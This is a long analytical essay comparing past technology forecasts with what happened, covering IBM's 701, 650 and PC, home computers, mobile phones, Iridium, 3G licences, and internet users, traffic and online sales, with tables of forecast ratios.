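Both figures for the 701 come from Watson Jr. He gave the figure of five to shareholders in 1953, and wrote in his 1990 memoir that two of his managers had thought they could find thirty customers. IBM built 19 machines, fewer than the managers had estimated. But the 701 cost more to make than IBM had expected, and the company doubled the monthly rent after they made their estimate. To Watson's amazement, customers still paid. If the managers' estimate assumed the original rent, 19 machines at twice that rent brought in about 27% more than they had expected.

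The underestimate for the 650 was much larger. IBM now says that its executives expected to sell only 50 or so, and the Computer History Museum's *IBM 650 System* gives the same forecast. IBM had aimed the 650 at scientists and engineers, but businesses adopted it for payroll, billing and stock control. Its first customer, an insurance company, used it to calculate commissions for 7,000 agents. The rent was below $4,000 a month, which suited companies that had outgrown punched-card equipment but did not want to move straight to a very large computer. IBM also gave universities about 100 computers during the 1950s on condition that they taught computing, which trained many of the future users of its machines.

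Two groups at IBM made very different sales forecasts for its 1981 PC from much the same facts. The team that designed it expected to sell a million in three years. Carroll reports that the corporate planners cut this to 200,000, at a time when IBM sold only about 2,500 mainframes (its large computers) a year. The PC passed 200,000 in a little over a year and reached a million on the design team's schedule. The factory spent two and a half years trying to catch up with demand.

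Tobkin and Garstka (2004), two consultants writing in the *Financial Times*, give a different figure for the planners' forecast, fewer than 350,000 sales, all to hobbyists and engineers. That would make the ratio about 3. In either version, the forecast was several times too low.

Mainframes were a poor guide to a machine that an office worker could buy in a shop. The planners could have looked at other small computers. *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), a history of the machine, reports that these were already selling in the hundreds of thousands by 1980, and that forecasters expected sales to keep growing by 40% a year. The PC team was closer to the customers, and its leader, Don Estridge, had owned an Apple II since 1977. But the team also had every reason to promise high sales, and such promises are usually forgotten when the product fails. Bill Gates, whose company Microsoft supplied the operating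 system, says he didn't expect the PC to do especially well either.

IBM's large underestimates were for machines that cost far less than its usual ones and reached customers it had not served before. For the 701, which went to the kind of customer IBM already knew, one estimate was too low and the other too high.

### A computer in every home

After the PC succeeded in offices, almost everyone in the industry expected every home to have at least one computer soon, according to an essay on Fourmilab, the website of the software entrepreneur John Walker. They expected people to use it to write, read, draw, shop, bank and communicate, and all the major companies planned around this. But after an initial burst, sales to homes stalled.

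Suppose "every home" meant that half of American households would have a computer by 1993, about ten years after the forecast. Many enthusiasts expected more than that. Census Bureau surveys show how many households actually had one.

| Year | Share of US households with a computer |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 8% |
| 1989 | 15% |
| 1993 | 23% |
| 1997 | 37% |
| 2000 | 51% |

The ratio of actual to forecast adoption for 1993 is 0.46, and adoption reached the forecast level in 2000, seven years late. Some companies lost a great deal of money on home computers. Texas Instruments left the market in 1983. IBM had been too cautious about the PC, then launched a home version, the PCjr, and dropped it in 1985.

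Price doesn't explain the delay very well. By 1983 a Commodore 64, one of the most popular home computers, cost about $200, which many families could afford. But there was little to do with a home computer on its own besides playing games, typing and learning to program. Shopping, banking and communicating require other people, shops and banks to be on the same network, and in 1983 hardly any were.

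Businesses had better reasons than families to buy computers. Carroll notes that the Apple II did not sell well until the VisiCalc spreadsheet came out for it in 1979, and that a later spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, similarly boosted sales of the IBM PC. Lotus 1-2-3 cost about $500 at launch. A company could easily recover that in staff time, but few families had accounts complicated enough to need the program, which cost more than twice as much as a Commodore 64.

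Observers were still disappointed in the early 1990s, as two articles in Elon University's database of old predictions show. Paul Saffo, a futurist, wrote in the *New York Times* in 1991 that PC users had dreamed of electronic cottages and settled for word processors and spreadsheets. In 1992 Tom Forester argued that home life was basically unchanged and that automated "homes of the future" had not interested consumers. Both described the 1980s fairly, but they were writing just before ownership began to climb faster. It more than doubled between 1993 and 2000. By Census Bureau figures, about half of the households with a computer had internet access in 1997, and about four-fifths did in 2000.

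It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the internet. A logistic curve fitted to the ownership figures for 1984 and 1993, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches half of households in about 2002, only two years after the actual date. With a ceiling of 60%, which would have seemed reasonable to many people in 1993, the date becomes 2007. Falling prices for more capable machines probably helped too, as did the growing number of people who had learned to use a computer at work.

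## How far off were forecasts for mobile phones?

Forecasters underestimated mobile phones by more than they did electricity or most computers. American forecasts made four to six years ahead were too low by a factor of two to five, and a 1984 forecast for 2000 was too low by a factor of about 50. The best-known forecast, of 900,000 American subscribers in 2000, was too low by a factor of about 120, if the story is accurate. But companies in the industry also spent billions on satellite phones and mobile data licences, expecting customers who came many years late or not at all.

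### Where the 900,000 came from

According to the usual story, AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, asked the consulting firm McKinsey around 1980 how many Americans would have cellular phones in 2000. McKinsey forecast 900,000 (the actual number was 109 million), and AT&T gave up the cellular business.

The figure was in print by August 1993, when AT&T agreed to buy McCaw, the largest American cellular operator. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* reported that a study by an unnamed consultant had apparently persuaded AT&T's executives to play down cellular in the early 1980s. About a year later, two marketing professors, Sheth and Sisodia, credited the forecast to AT&T's own research arm, Bell Labs. Sheldon Hochheiser, a historian writing for the engineers' association IEEE-USA, attributes it to McKinsey in 1983. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*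 also names McKinsey but gives the date as 1980. According to LittleSis' *McCaw Cellular*, an online database entry, Craig McCaw came across the forecast in an AT&T document in 1981, which would rule out 1983.

Accounts also differ on whether the forecast covered the United States or the whole world. In October 1999, *The Economist* gave 900,000 as the forecast for the world, and So What?'s newsletter item *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* repeats that version. The world had about 740 million mobile subscriptions at the end of 2000, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 800 instead of 120. The figure for the actual American total varies too. In a 2004 talk summarised in *Wayne Perry*, Perry, a board member of AT&T Wireless, compared a forecast of up to a million with 97 million, the count in the middle of 2000. The count at the end of that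 year was 109 million.

None of these accounts quotes the study or gives its title. AT&T probably did receive a forecast of about 900,000 American subscribers for 2000, since people in and around the industry were repeating the figure by the early 1990s. The attribution to McKinsey is plausible but rests on later accounts, and the reasoning behind the number is known only second-hand.

Other people at AT&T expected more. In 1979 Young wrote in *Advanced Mobile Phone Service*, a paper introducing the system in Bell Labs' journal, that it would be affordable to "a sizable segment of the public". AT&T then ran a trial in Chicago with 2,000 customers. Davis reports in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* that when companies first applied for licences in 1982, the usual estimate based on the trial was that 2% of the population would subscribe. That was about 4.6 million people, five times the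 famous figure, though the estimate did not include a date.

It is also unclear whether the forecast made AT&T leave the business. AT&T lost its cellular operations when it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. Gregson, in *Breaking Ma Bell*, calls the reason an industry legend. Some people say AT&T believed the low forecasts, others that it was concentrating on competition elsewhere, and others that it wanted to keep cellular but assumed the government would refuse. The settlement did not mention cellular. When a reporter asked about it at the press conference in January 1982, AT&T's executives conferred briefly and said cellular would go to the local companies. A study written in 1983 would have come too late to influence that decision.

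McCaw drew the opposite conclusion from the same number. LittleSis reports that licences then sold for $4.50 per person living in the area they covered, or about $1 billion for the whole country. The average subscriber paid $197 a month in 1985, according to Sheth and Sisodia, and at that rate 900,000 subscribers would bring in $2.1 billion a year. Operators still had to build the networks, but even a forecast too low by a factor of 120 may have been high enough to justify buying licences.

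### Forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s

In August 1984, ten months after the first American network opened, Leinster forecast nearly a million subscribers by 1990 in *Mobile phones*, a *Fortune* article that is still available in full. An industry survey reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Cellular Phones Gain New Users* (1990) found about 4.4 million in the middle of that year, 860,000 of them added in the previous six months, which implies about 3.5 million at the start of the year. Anderson's *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry* (1995) gives 5.3 million for 1990 as a whole. The actual number was therefore about 3.5 to 5.3 times the forecast, depending on the count. The industry reached its first million in October 1987, two to three years earlier than forecast.

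However, Leinster's forecast was a minimum, and as a minimum it was correct. He expected nearly a million subscribers even if subscribing got no cheaper, which he thought unlikely, and he said the number scarcely measured the potential. He also quoted estimates that Americans would spend $4 billion a year on calls ten years later. In about 1994, Sheth and Sisodia put the number of subscribers at 20 million and the average bill at about $70 a month, or roughly $17 billion a year, four times the estimate.

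Few people in the industry made much higher forecasts. In early 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director of the operator Telephone and Data Systems, predicted more than 2 million American subscribers by the end of the century. This seemed boastful when fewer than 50,000 people had signed up, according to *Robust carrier growth, consolidation has kept marketers busy* (2008) in the trade paper RCR Wireless. A former head of AT&T's cellular business recalled in RCR Wireless that new operators found it nearly impossible to raise money on Wall Street.

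Forecasts were still too low after ten years of growth. According to RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999), people joked about the early forecasts at the industry's tenth birthday in 1993, when analysts expected the market to reach 25 million subscribers by 1997. It passed that number by February 1995 and, according to Gregson's *Cellular licenses*, had reached 50 million by 1997.

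Operators' forecasts for their own first few months were much more accurate. Davis describes a survey of 27 networks that had been open for at least three months. After six months they had 14% more subscribers than forecast, and the three largest markets had 20% more. One group of mid-sized markets had slightly fewer than forecast.

The survey firm, Compucon, then raised its five-year projections. For the three largest markets it now expected an average of 21,200 subscribers after one year and 90,900 after five, or about 17,000 more each year. Because the yearly additions were roughly constant, projected growth fell from 89% in the second year to 24% in the fifth. But the national total was still growing by about 50% in 1990, seven years after launch. Some of that growth came from networks opening in new places, so the comparison is rough. Compucon had corrected the starting level, but it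 seems to have expected percentage growth to slow too quickly.

### Europe and poorer countries

European telephone companies agreed on a common digital standard, GSM, in 1987, and the first GSM networks opened in the early 1990s. In a 1994 policy paper on mobile communications, the European Commission forecast about 40 million users in the European Union by 2000. The twelve countries that belonged to the Union in 1994 had about 220 million subscriptions at the end of 2000, or 5.5 times the forecast. Some of those were second phones or prepaid numbers no longer in use. Even if a quarter of all subscriptions were, the forecast was too low by a factor of about four.

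Worldwide forecasts were also low. Sheth and Sisodia reported in about 1994 that the industry widely expected well over 100 million subscribers in 1998, a forecast the two considered conservative. There were about 320 million.

Analysts also noticed that cellular service was reaching much poorer countries. Average annual income per person in countries launching a network was $14,500 in 1984, and the analysts expected it to fall to $600 by 1998. Some of the poorest countries were already using mobile networks in place of landlines they had never built.

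The Indian government seems to have underestimated how quickly phones would spread. Its 1999 telecommunications policy aimed for 7 telephones per 100 people by 2005 and 15 by 2010, counting landlines and mobiles together. India had about 11 per 100 people at the end of 2005 and about 66 at the end of 2010, when nearly all were mobile. The policy's figures were targets, though, and a government may set a target above or below what it expects.

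| Forecaster and year | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study for AT&T, about 1980 (original not published) | US subscribers, 2000 | 900,000 | 109 million | about 120 |
| Donald Porter, 1984 | US subscribers, 2000 | over 2 million | 109 million | about 50 |
| Leinster, 1984 (a floor) | US subscribers, 1990 | nearly 1 million | 3.5 to 5.3 million | 3.5 to 5.3 |
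| US analysts, 1993 | US subscribers, 1997 | 25 million | 50 million | 2 |
| European Commission, 1994 | EU users, 2000 | about 40 million | about 220 million | 5.5 |
| Industry, about 1994 | World subscribers, 1998 | over 100 million | about 320 million | about 3 |
| Indian government, 1999 (a target) | Telephones per 100 people, 2010 | 15 | 66 | 4.4 |

### From car phones to a mass market

Forecasters in the early 1980s were mostly estimating demand for a better car phone. According to Hochheiser, AT&T saw cellular as a better way to provide telephone service to moving vehicles. It had offered car phone service since 1946, but had so few radio channels that it limited the service to 40,000 customers. In New York, 2,000 subscribers shared 12 channels and typically waited half an hour to make a call. There was also a long waiting list, so forecasters knew that some people wanted the service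 badly.

The first cellular car phones cost about $2,500 installed, and the only portable phone cost more than $4,000. In Washington a subscriber paid $25 a month plus 27 to 45 cents a minute. Only rich people and those who could charge the expense to a business would pay that much. In 1988 businesses still bought 71% of the phones sold in the United States.

Some people in the industry predicted that prices would fall. John Roach, who ran the electronics retailer Tandy, told *Fortune* in 1984 that few products priced above $1,000, other than cars, sold to a mass market, and that phones might cost about that much within two years. Martin Cooper, who had led the development of Motorola's portable phone, expected portables to cost as little as $1,000 within five years. By 1994 the cheapest phones cost less than $100, and operators gave many away to people who signed a contract.

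Operators could afford to subsidize phones because they earned their money from monthly bills. By Sheth and Sisodia's figures, an operator spent about $500 to win a customer, including the phone subsidy. About 3% of customers left each month, so the average customer stayed for about 33 months and, at $70 a month, paid about $2,300. A forecaster who asked how many people would pay $2,500 for a phone was therefore using a price that most later customers were never charged.

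Mobile phones became popular with ordinary households even though calls stayed expensive. By 1994, personal customers slightly outnumbered business customers. The government had licensed only two operators in each area, and congressional auditors found in 1993 that their prices were nearly the same in at least two-thirds of areas. Vanston and Rogers observed in 1995 that operators still sold cellular as a premium service, partly because they had limited capacity and plenty of eager customers. They also noted that many users rationed their calls.

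Competition then brought prices down. Anderson reported that two operators entered the British market in 1993 and 1994 and charged up to 40% less than the existing ones. The American government auctioned licences in 1995 to new operators, most of which planned to open within two years. Their digital networks could carry more than three times as many conversations as the old ones on the same radio channels, so operators had room for customers who paid less. The number of American subscribers rose from 25 million in early 1995 to 109 million at the end of 2000.

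Prepaid service brought in people whom operators had previously turned away. A contract customer must be an adult with a good credit record, but a prepaid customer pays in advance, so the operator takes no risk of nonpayment. This mattered most in poorer countries, where few people had bank accounts or regular incomes. A forecast based on the number of people who could pass a credit check would have missed most of the eventual market there.

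Even before the new American operators started service, the average bill had fallen from $197 a month in 1985 to about $70 in 1994, as more casual users joined. Revenue therefore grew much more slowly than the number of subscribers.

### Satellite phones

Iridium, a company backed by Motorola, opened a satellite phone service in November 1998 after spending about $5 billion, much of it on 66 satellites that could connect a call from anywhere on Earth. Iridium and its backers had hoped for about 500,000 customers by the end of 1999, but it had about 20,000 when it filed for bankruptcy that August. Even if all of them had stayed until December, the forecast ratio would have been 0.04, an overestimate about as large in logarithmic terms as a 25-fold underestimate.

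Motorola's engineers conceived the Iridium satellite phone system in the late 1980s, when business travellers often could not use their mobile phones in other cities or countries. By 1998, GSM customers could make calls across most of Europe and in much of Asia with a pocket-sized phone. Iridium's phone weighed about a pound, cost about $3,000 and did not work well indoors, and calls cost several dollars a minute. Like almost everyone, Iridium had underestimated ordinary mobile networks, so its forecast for its own service was far too high.

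New owners bought the business, including its satellites, for $25 million. Iridium didn't reach 500,000 subscribers until about 2011, and many of those subscriptions were for tracking devices rather than phones.

### Third-generation licences

By 2000 mobile operators had seen forecasts fall short for a decade, and they expected the next generation of networks, 3G, to earn large sums from data services such as web browsing and video calls. In April 2000 five operators paid the British government a total of £22.5 billion for 3G licences, and that August six companies paid the German government a total of about €50 billion.

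The British price was about £380 per person in the country, or roughly $600 at the time. After adjusting for inflation, that is about 70 times the $4.50 per person that sellers of American licences were asking when McCaw became interested. An operator with 12 million customers that paid £4.5 billion for its licence would need about £4 a month more from each customer to recover that sum over 15 years at 10% interest, before paying for any equipment.

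Customers did not start spending that much more. strategy+business reported that demand for early mobile data services remained low, that phone screens were too small for the browsing and buying people did on computers, and that consumers had not shown they were willing to pay. The first British 3G network opened only in March 2003. In Germany, two of the six licence holders, Quam and MobilCom, each paid about €8.4 billion and gave up without opening a 3G network.

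The bids are only indirect evidence of what the operators expected to earn. An established operator without a 3G licence risked losing its existing customers to rivals, so it had reason to pay more than the new services alone were worth.

Mobile data became a mass market after 2007, when smartphones with large touchscreens and app stores gave people more reason to use it. The operators were roughly right that people would use the internet on their phones all day, but most expected this about five years too early, and they had borrowed heavily to pay for the licences.

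## How far off were forecasts for the internet?

Market researchers in the mid-1990s mostly underestimated how many people would soon use the internet, by a factor of two to five, but forecasts of traffic, online sales and connected devices were too high. Americans' online shopping in 2004 was about 40% of what one leading firm had predicted in 1999. A popular claim about traffic growth, extended over three years, was too high by a factor of about 250.

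### Videotex, 1982

In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, published a study of teletext and videotex, two systems for showing text on a home television or a cheap terminal. Teletext was one-way, like broadcasting, while videotex let the household send messages back. Tydeman, Lipinski and their co-authors expected such services to be fairly widespread by 1998. According to Pew Research Center, they thought people would use them for messages, shopping, banking and finding information, which is close to what people did on the internet.

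Reports of the study's main forecast differ. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982) reported that close to 40% of American households could use teletext by the early 1990s. A newspaper report quoted on the blog barnoldlaw (2011) put the figure at 40% of households with two-way videotex by the end of the century.

Teletext never caught on in the United States, so in Walton's version the forecast ratio is close to zero. In the other version, the ratio depends on whether the internet counts as videotex. If it does, the forecast was almost exactly right, since about 42% of households had internet access in August 2000, according to the Census Bureau. Walton notes that the authors also used "videotex" for any system that brings electronic information into the home, which is a good reason to count the internet.

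*The Market for New Residential Services* (Carey, 1991) reports that companies in the early 1980s forecast between 4 million and 25 million American videotex households by 1990. About one million households were subscribers in December of that year. Knight-Ridder, a newspaper publisher, spent about $50 million on a videotex service called Viewtron and closed it in 1986. Viewtron at first required a terminal that cost $900 and had no other use. In France, the state telephone company gave terminals away, and millions of households used them.

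Most American services offered households large amounts of information. Carey concluded that consumers mainly wanted to communicate with other people, but also wanted entertainment, useful tools and brief items such as weather and sports scores.

### Users

*Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) collected 244 predictions published between 1993 and 1995, mostly in the American press. Many were about how the internet would change democracy, trade or education, and few of those can be judged right or wrong. The two best-known sceptics were Clifford Stoll, who argued in a 1995 book that enthusiasts were overselling computer networks, and Robert Metcalfe, who wrongly predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996.

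Even the number of users at the time was uncertain. Lesk (1997), in *Projections for Making Money on the Web*, listed mid-1996 estimates of web users that ranged from 9 million to 42 million. That year the consultancy New Networks Institute argued in *Inter-NOT* that the internet was not a mass market because only 15 million Americans, about 6% of the population, were online. Two years later about a quarter of Americans were online, and by 2000 almost half were.

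The lowest of Lesk's estimates came from the bank Morgan Stanley. Its analysts Mary Meeker and Chris DePuy prepared the *Internet Report* in 1995, and the bank published it in 1996. According to Business Insider's *From clip art to Comic Sans*, the report estimated that the world had 150 million PC users and that 6% of them had used the web. The analysts thought access might be ubiquitous among PC users within a decade. Tech Monitor reported that the bank forecast about 152 million internet users for 2000, almost the same as its estimate of existing PC users.

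About 400 million people used the internet in 2000. eWeek's *eFiles* (2001) gives 414 million for the end of the year, and Penn State's *Internet Users and Usage* gives 394 million for 2000. Morgan Stanley's forecast was too low by a factor of about 2.6. Most PC users did go online, but so did many people who had not owned a PC in 1996.

Other market researchers' forecasts were also too low. In December 1994 the president of INPUT, a research firm, predicted that the number of users would grow from 25 million to more than 200 million by 2000, about half the actual figure. In 1995 Forrester Research predicted 34.9 million users in 1998. In a 1999 article quoted by Elon University, Evan Schwartz put the actual number at over 100 million, and later estimates from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, put it at about 190 million. Schwartz complained that such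 low forecasts had let companies think they could wait before going online.

Enthusiasts' forecasts were too high. The futurist John Naisbitt said in December 1995 that there could be a billion users by 2000, and Nicholas Negroponte, who ran a research laboratory at MIT, also predicted a billion. Alan Meckler, who published an internet magazine and ran trade shows, agreed with forecasts of 700 million or more, according to Elon University. The world reached a billion users in 2005, according to the Internet Society (2014), five years later than Naisbitt and Negroponte had suggested. Naisbitt's forecast for 2000 was too high by almost exactly the same factor as Morgan Stanley's was too low.

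Forecasts made closer to 2000 had smaller errors. In April 1999 Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, expected more than 300 million users by the end of 2000, according to Engage Web's *When will everybody be on the internet?* But his long-range forecast, which he called conservative, was almost 3 billion users in 2047. The world had 3 billion in 2014, 33 years earlier. In 2001 the research company eTForecasts predicted 1.17 billion users for 2005, about 15% too many.

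### The slowdown of 2005

In the mid-2000s several analysts concluded that internet growth was ending. Ipsos' *Internet Adoption Slowing* reported that the online population of 12 leading markets had grown only 5% in 2005, down from 20% the year before. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), Theodore Modis, a physicist who had been fitting S-curves for two decades, applied them to the share of people using the internet. He found that growth in that share was slowing everywhere, with 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of everyone else online. He concluded that the boom years were over and that significant growth outside the United States and Europe would have to wait a couple of decades.

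Eight per cent of the rest of the world was about 440 million people, and China alone had about that many users by the end of 2010. The number of internet users worldwide doubled between 2005 and 2010. ITU's *Year in Review 2025* (2025) puts it at 6 billion, about three-quarters of the world's population, in 2025, when Modis's two-decade forecast period ended.

Modis was right that growth in users was slowing in percentage terms, from about 20% a year between 2000 and 2005 to about 15% a year over the next five years. But the world added about 600 million users in the first period and about a billion in the second. A world total combines many national S-curves that start at different times. In 2005 the rich countries had most of the users and had passed the middle of their curves, so the total seemed to be levelling off while the poorer countries had barely started. Fitted curves also tend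 to put the ceiling too low, as Modis later warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007).

Simpler methods gave similar errors. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, printed a forecast that internet use in China, India, Mexico, Brazil and Indonesia together would rise from 5% of the population in 2004 to 10% in 2010. By ITU figures it reached about 22%. The forecast assumed 35 million new users a year and described this as average growth of 25%. Adding 35 million users is growth of about 25% in the first year but only about 12% by the fifth, because the total has doubled by then. Five years of 25% annual growth would have brought the five countries to about 14%, still well below the actual 22%.

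In 2007 a European research group forecast that the world would pass 1.5 billion internet users by the end of 2010. Its figure for the United States was 266 million, according to just4business' *12 billion people use the internet worldwide* (2007), whose title should say 1.2 billion. The world had about 2.1 billion users in 2010, according to *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures* (2013), and the United States had about 220 million. The group's forecast was too low for the world and too high for the United States, where internet use was nearly saturated.

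Forecasting had become easier by 2012, when about a third of the world was online. Forrester predicted 3.5 billion users for 2017 (TechZone360, *Half of Humans will use Internet by 2017*, 2012), and ITU's estimate for 2017 was also about 3.5 billion.

### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s executives, officials and journalists often said that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or every 100 days. *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, traces one influential version of this claim. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published the 100-day figure as an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest operators of the internet's main long-distance links, or backbone. The department cited another company's paper, which credited the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET.

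Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, found in *Internet growth*, a paper from about 2001, that American backbone traffic had been roughly doubling each year. He showed that anyone could have used arithmetic to check the claim that it was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would grow 16-fold a year, or about 17 million-fold in six years. The backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so by the end of 2000 each of the world's internet users, generously assumed to number 500 million, would have been sending or receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

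Traffic had grown that fast for a short time, about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996 together, and people kept repeating the rate after it had fallen. Odlyzko had little direct data after 1994 because most companies kept their traffic secret, so he pieced together his estimates from many sources. The Swiss academic network did publish its statistics, and traffic on its link from the United States grew a steady 88% a year from 1996 to 2001. When the network tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic jumped only briefly, which is evidence against the idea that a shortage of capacity was holding back much faster growth.

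Some of the confusion was about what was doubling. In May 2000 O'Dell said the capacity of UUNET's network doubled every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. At the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNET, recalled in an email quoted by Min (2010) that she had understood O'Dell's 100-day figure to mean UUNET's own traffic, not the whole internet's.

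The claim described current growth, so it became a forecast only when people extended it into the future. James Crowe, who ran Level 3 Communications, a company building a fibre-optic network, did so in late 2000. He told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the supply of fibre in the United States could not possibly meet demand within a few years.

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1997, it would have grown about 2,000-fold in three years, but it grew about eightfold. The number of Americans online roughly doubled in those years, so the claim implied that traffic per user would grow about 1,000-fold, when it actually grew about fourfold.

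Telephone and network companies laid far more fibre than this traffic needed. Analysts estimated in 2002 that carriers were using only about 3% of the long-distance fibre in the United States. Two large builders, Global Crossing and UUNET's owner WorldCom, went bankrupt that year, though WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value.

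The traffic claim was only part of the reason for the unused fibre. Once a company has dug a trench, extra strands cost little, so it lays more than it expects to need soon. New equipment also let each strand carry dozens of signals at once, so the same traffic needed fewer strands. Odlyzko pointed out that customers prefer lightly used links because these respond faster, just as people buy fast computers and leave them idle most of the time. Still, builders needed a demand forecast to raise money, and many used one that was wrong by a factor of hundreds. Companies building AI data centres also need demand forecasts to raise money.

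The correct growth rate was already in print. Lesk had written in January 1997 that the internet was doubling every year.

### Online sales, advertising and devices

Lesk also found that online shopping was already behind some forecasts. Estimates of online sales in 1995 ranged from $160 million to $575 million, and the research firm Killen & Associates expected $300 billion in 2000. To meet that forecast, online shopping would have had to grow within four years to at least five times the size of the American mail-order catalogue business, which sold about $46 billion to $60 billion of goods a year. The Census Bureau puts American online retail sales in 2000 at about $28 billion. If Killen's forecast covered the whole world, the error was smaller but still very large. Peapod, an online grocer with revenue of $16 million in 1995, predicted $750 million for 2000 and sold about $93 million.

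Later forecasts started from better data and were still too high. In 1998 Forrester predicted $108 billion of US online retail sales in 2003, and in 1999 it predicted $184 billion for 2004. The Census Bureau's figures for those years were about $57 billion and $73 billion, but they exclude leisure travel, which Forrester included. Adding travel would raise the 2004 figure to a little over $120 billion, about two-thirds of the forecast. Without travel, sales reached $108 billion in 2006, three years late, and $184 billion in 2011, seven years late.

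Forecasts of web advertising in 2000 were too low. Lesk collected forecasts ranging from $2 billion to $5 billion, but American advertisers spent about $8 billion. Part of that came from internet start-ups spending their investors' money, and the total fell to about $6 billion by 2002.

Two errors partly cancelled out in Morgan Stanley's advertising forecast. The bank multiplied its forecast of 152 million users by spending of $25 to $50 per user to get $3.8 billion to $7.6 billion. Actual spending worldwide was perhaps $10 billion, or about $25 for each of 400 million users. The top of the range was closest to the actual total, even though it assumed less than half the actual number of users and twice the actual spending per user.

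Lesk himself thought the surest way to make money was to sell connections. He imagined 50 million people paying $20 a month, or $12 billion a year. In 2000, about 44 million American households had internet access, mostly at around that price, for a total of about $10.5 billion a year.

During a later boom, companies made a similar overestimate for connected devices. In 2010 the head of Ericsson, a telecommunications equipment maker, predicted 50 billion by 2020, and the networking equipment maker Cisco published the same figure in 2011. Both companies stood to sell the equipment those devices would need. By 2015 Ericsson had cut its forecast to 28 billion, for 2021. The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 21.7 billion devices in 2020, nearly half of them phones, computers and similar devices. Cisco had counted 12.5 billion in 2010 and expected the number to double every five years.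 If the two counts are comparable, the number grew by about 6% a year rather than the 15% Cisco expected.

The table includes only forecasts with a number and a date.

| Forecaster and year | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, early 1980s | US videotex households, 1990 | 4 to 25 million | about 1 million | 0.25 to 0.04 |
| Tydeman, Lipinski and others, 1982 | US households with two-way videotex, 2000 | 40% | 42%, counting the internet | 1.0 |
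| INPUT, 1994 | World users, 2000 | over 200 million | about 400 million | 2 |
| Forrester, 1995 | World users, 1998 | 34.9 million | 100 to 190 million | 3 to 5 |
| Naisbitt, 1995 | World users, 2000 | 1 billion | about 400 million | 0.4 |
| Morgan Stanley, about 1996 | World users, 2000 | 152 million | about 400 million | 2.6 |
| eTForecasts, 2001 | World users, 2005 | 1.17 billion | about 1 billion | 0.9 |
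| Mail & Guardian, mid-2000s | Share online in five developing countries, 2010 | 10% | about 22% | 2.2 |
| European research group, 2007 | World users, 2010 | over 1.5 billion | about 2.1 billion | 1.4 |
| Forrester, 2012 | World users, 2017 | 3.5 billion | about 3.5 billion | 1.0 |
| 100-day doubling, extended from 1997 | Growth of US backbone traffic to 2000 | about 2,000-fold | about 8-fold | 0.004 |
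| Forrester, 1998 | US online retail sales, 2003 | $108 billion | about $57 billion | 0.5 |
| Forrester, 1999 | US online retail sales, 2004 | $184 billion | about $73 billion | 0.4 |
| Morgan Stanley, about 1997 | Web advertising, 2000 | $3.8 to 7.6 billion | about $10 billion | 2.6 to 1.3 |
| Cisco, 2011 | Connected devices, 2020 | 50 billion | about 22 billion | 0.4 |

### More users, less money

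The low forecasts of users and the high forecasts of traffic and sales mostly came from different years and different people. Market researchers made the low user forecasts between 1994 and 1997, when few people had seen the web and the number of existing users was uncertain. The traffic claim and Forrester's retail forecasts spread between 1998 and 2000, after user numbers had repeatedly beaten expectations. Some of the people repeating these claims and forecasts were raising money to build networks or online shops. Killen & Associates' forecast of $300 billion in online sales was an exception, since Lesk reported it in January 1997.

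Falling prices also tended to make forecasts of users too low and forecasts of revenue too high. In 1996 America Online, the largest American access provider, charged $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each extra hour, so 30 hours cost about $84. At the end of the year it switched to a flat price of about $20. This brought in people who would never have paid by the hour, and heavy users paid about a quarter as much as before. Most websites were also free. Someone who correctly forecast the number of users but assumed that each would keep paying the old hourly rates would have greatly overestimated revenue.

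People also went online faster than they changed how they shopped. Lesk cites a survey in which 13% of respondents bought books online but only 2% bought even casual clothes, which customers like to try on. Odlyzko observed that new products and services still took about a decade to become widespread on the internet, with the web itself the main exception.

Share prices also depended on assumptions about profit margins and which companies would win. Suppose an investor expects an industry to have 100 million customers who each spend $500 a year, and to keep 10% of that as profit, or $5 billion. If the industry instead gets 250 million customers who each spend $100, and competition cuts the margin to 2%, profit is $500 million. The investor underestimated the number of customers by a factor of 2.5 and overestimated profit by a factor of ten. Competition hurt fibre companies in this way. The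 prices they charged collapsed after several of them built similar networks along the same routes.

Belief in very fast growth made high prices for internet companies seem reasonable. Odlyzko pointed out that if the internet really grew 16-fold each year, the first company into a market might gain an unbeatable lead, so almost no price for it would be too high. The Nasdaq index, which included most internet companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of internet users rose by about half over roughly the same period. The index did not return to its 2000 peak until 2015, when the internet had more than seven times as many users as in 2000.

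## Do forecasts of new technologies lean towards underestimation?

Forecasts of mobile phones and internet users were mostly too low, but both technologies succeeded. Several researchers have instead taken a collection of old forecasts and checked what became of each one. In most of these collections, more than half of the predicted products and inventions arrived late, stayed small or never appeared. However, most of these studies scored forecasts in a way that could not detect an underestimate, and left out technologies that nobody had forecast.

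### Counting only the successes

Suppose forecasters predict that each of 100 new technologies will reach 10 million users, but half reach 2 million and half reach 50 million. The ratio of actual to forecast users is 0.2 for the first half and 5 for the second. The logs of these ratios average to zero, so the forecasts as a group don't lean towards underestimation or overestimation.

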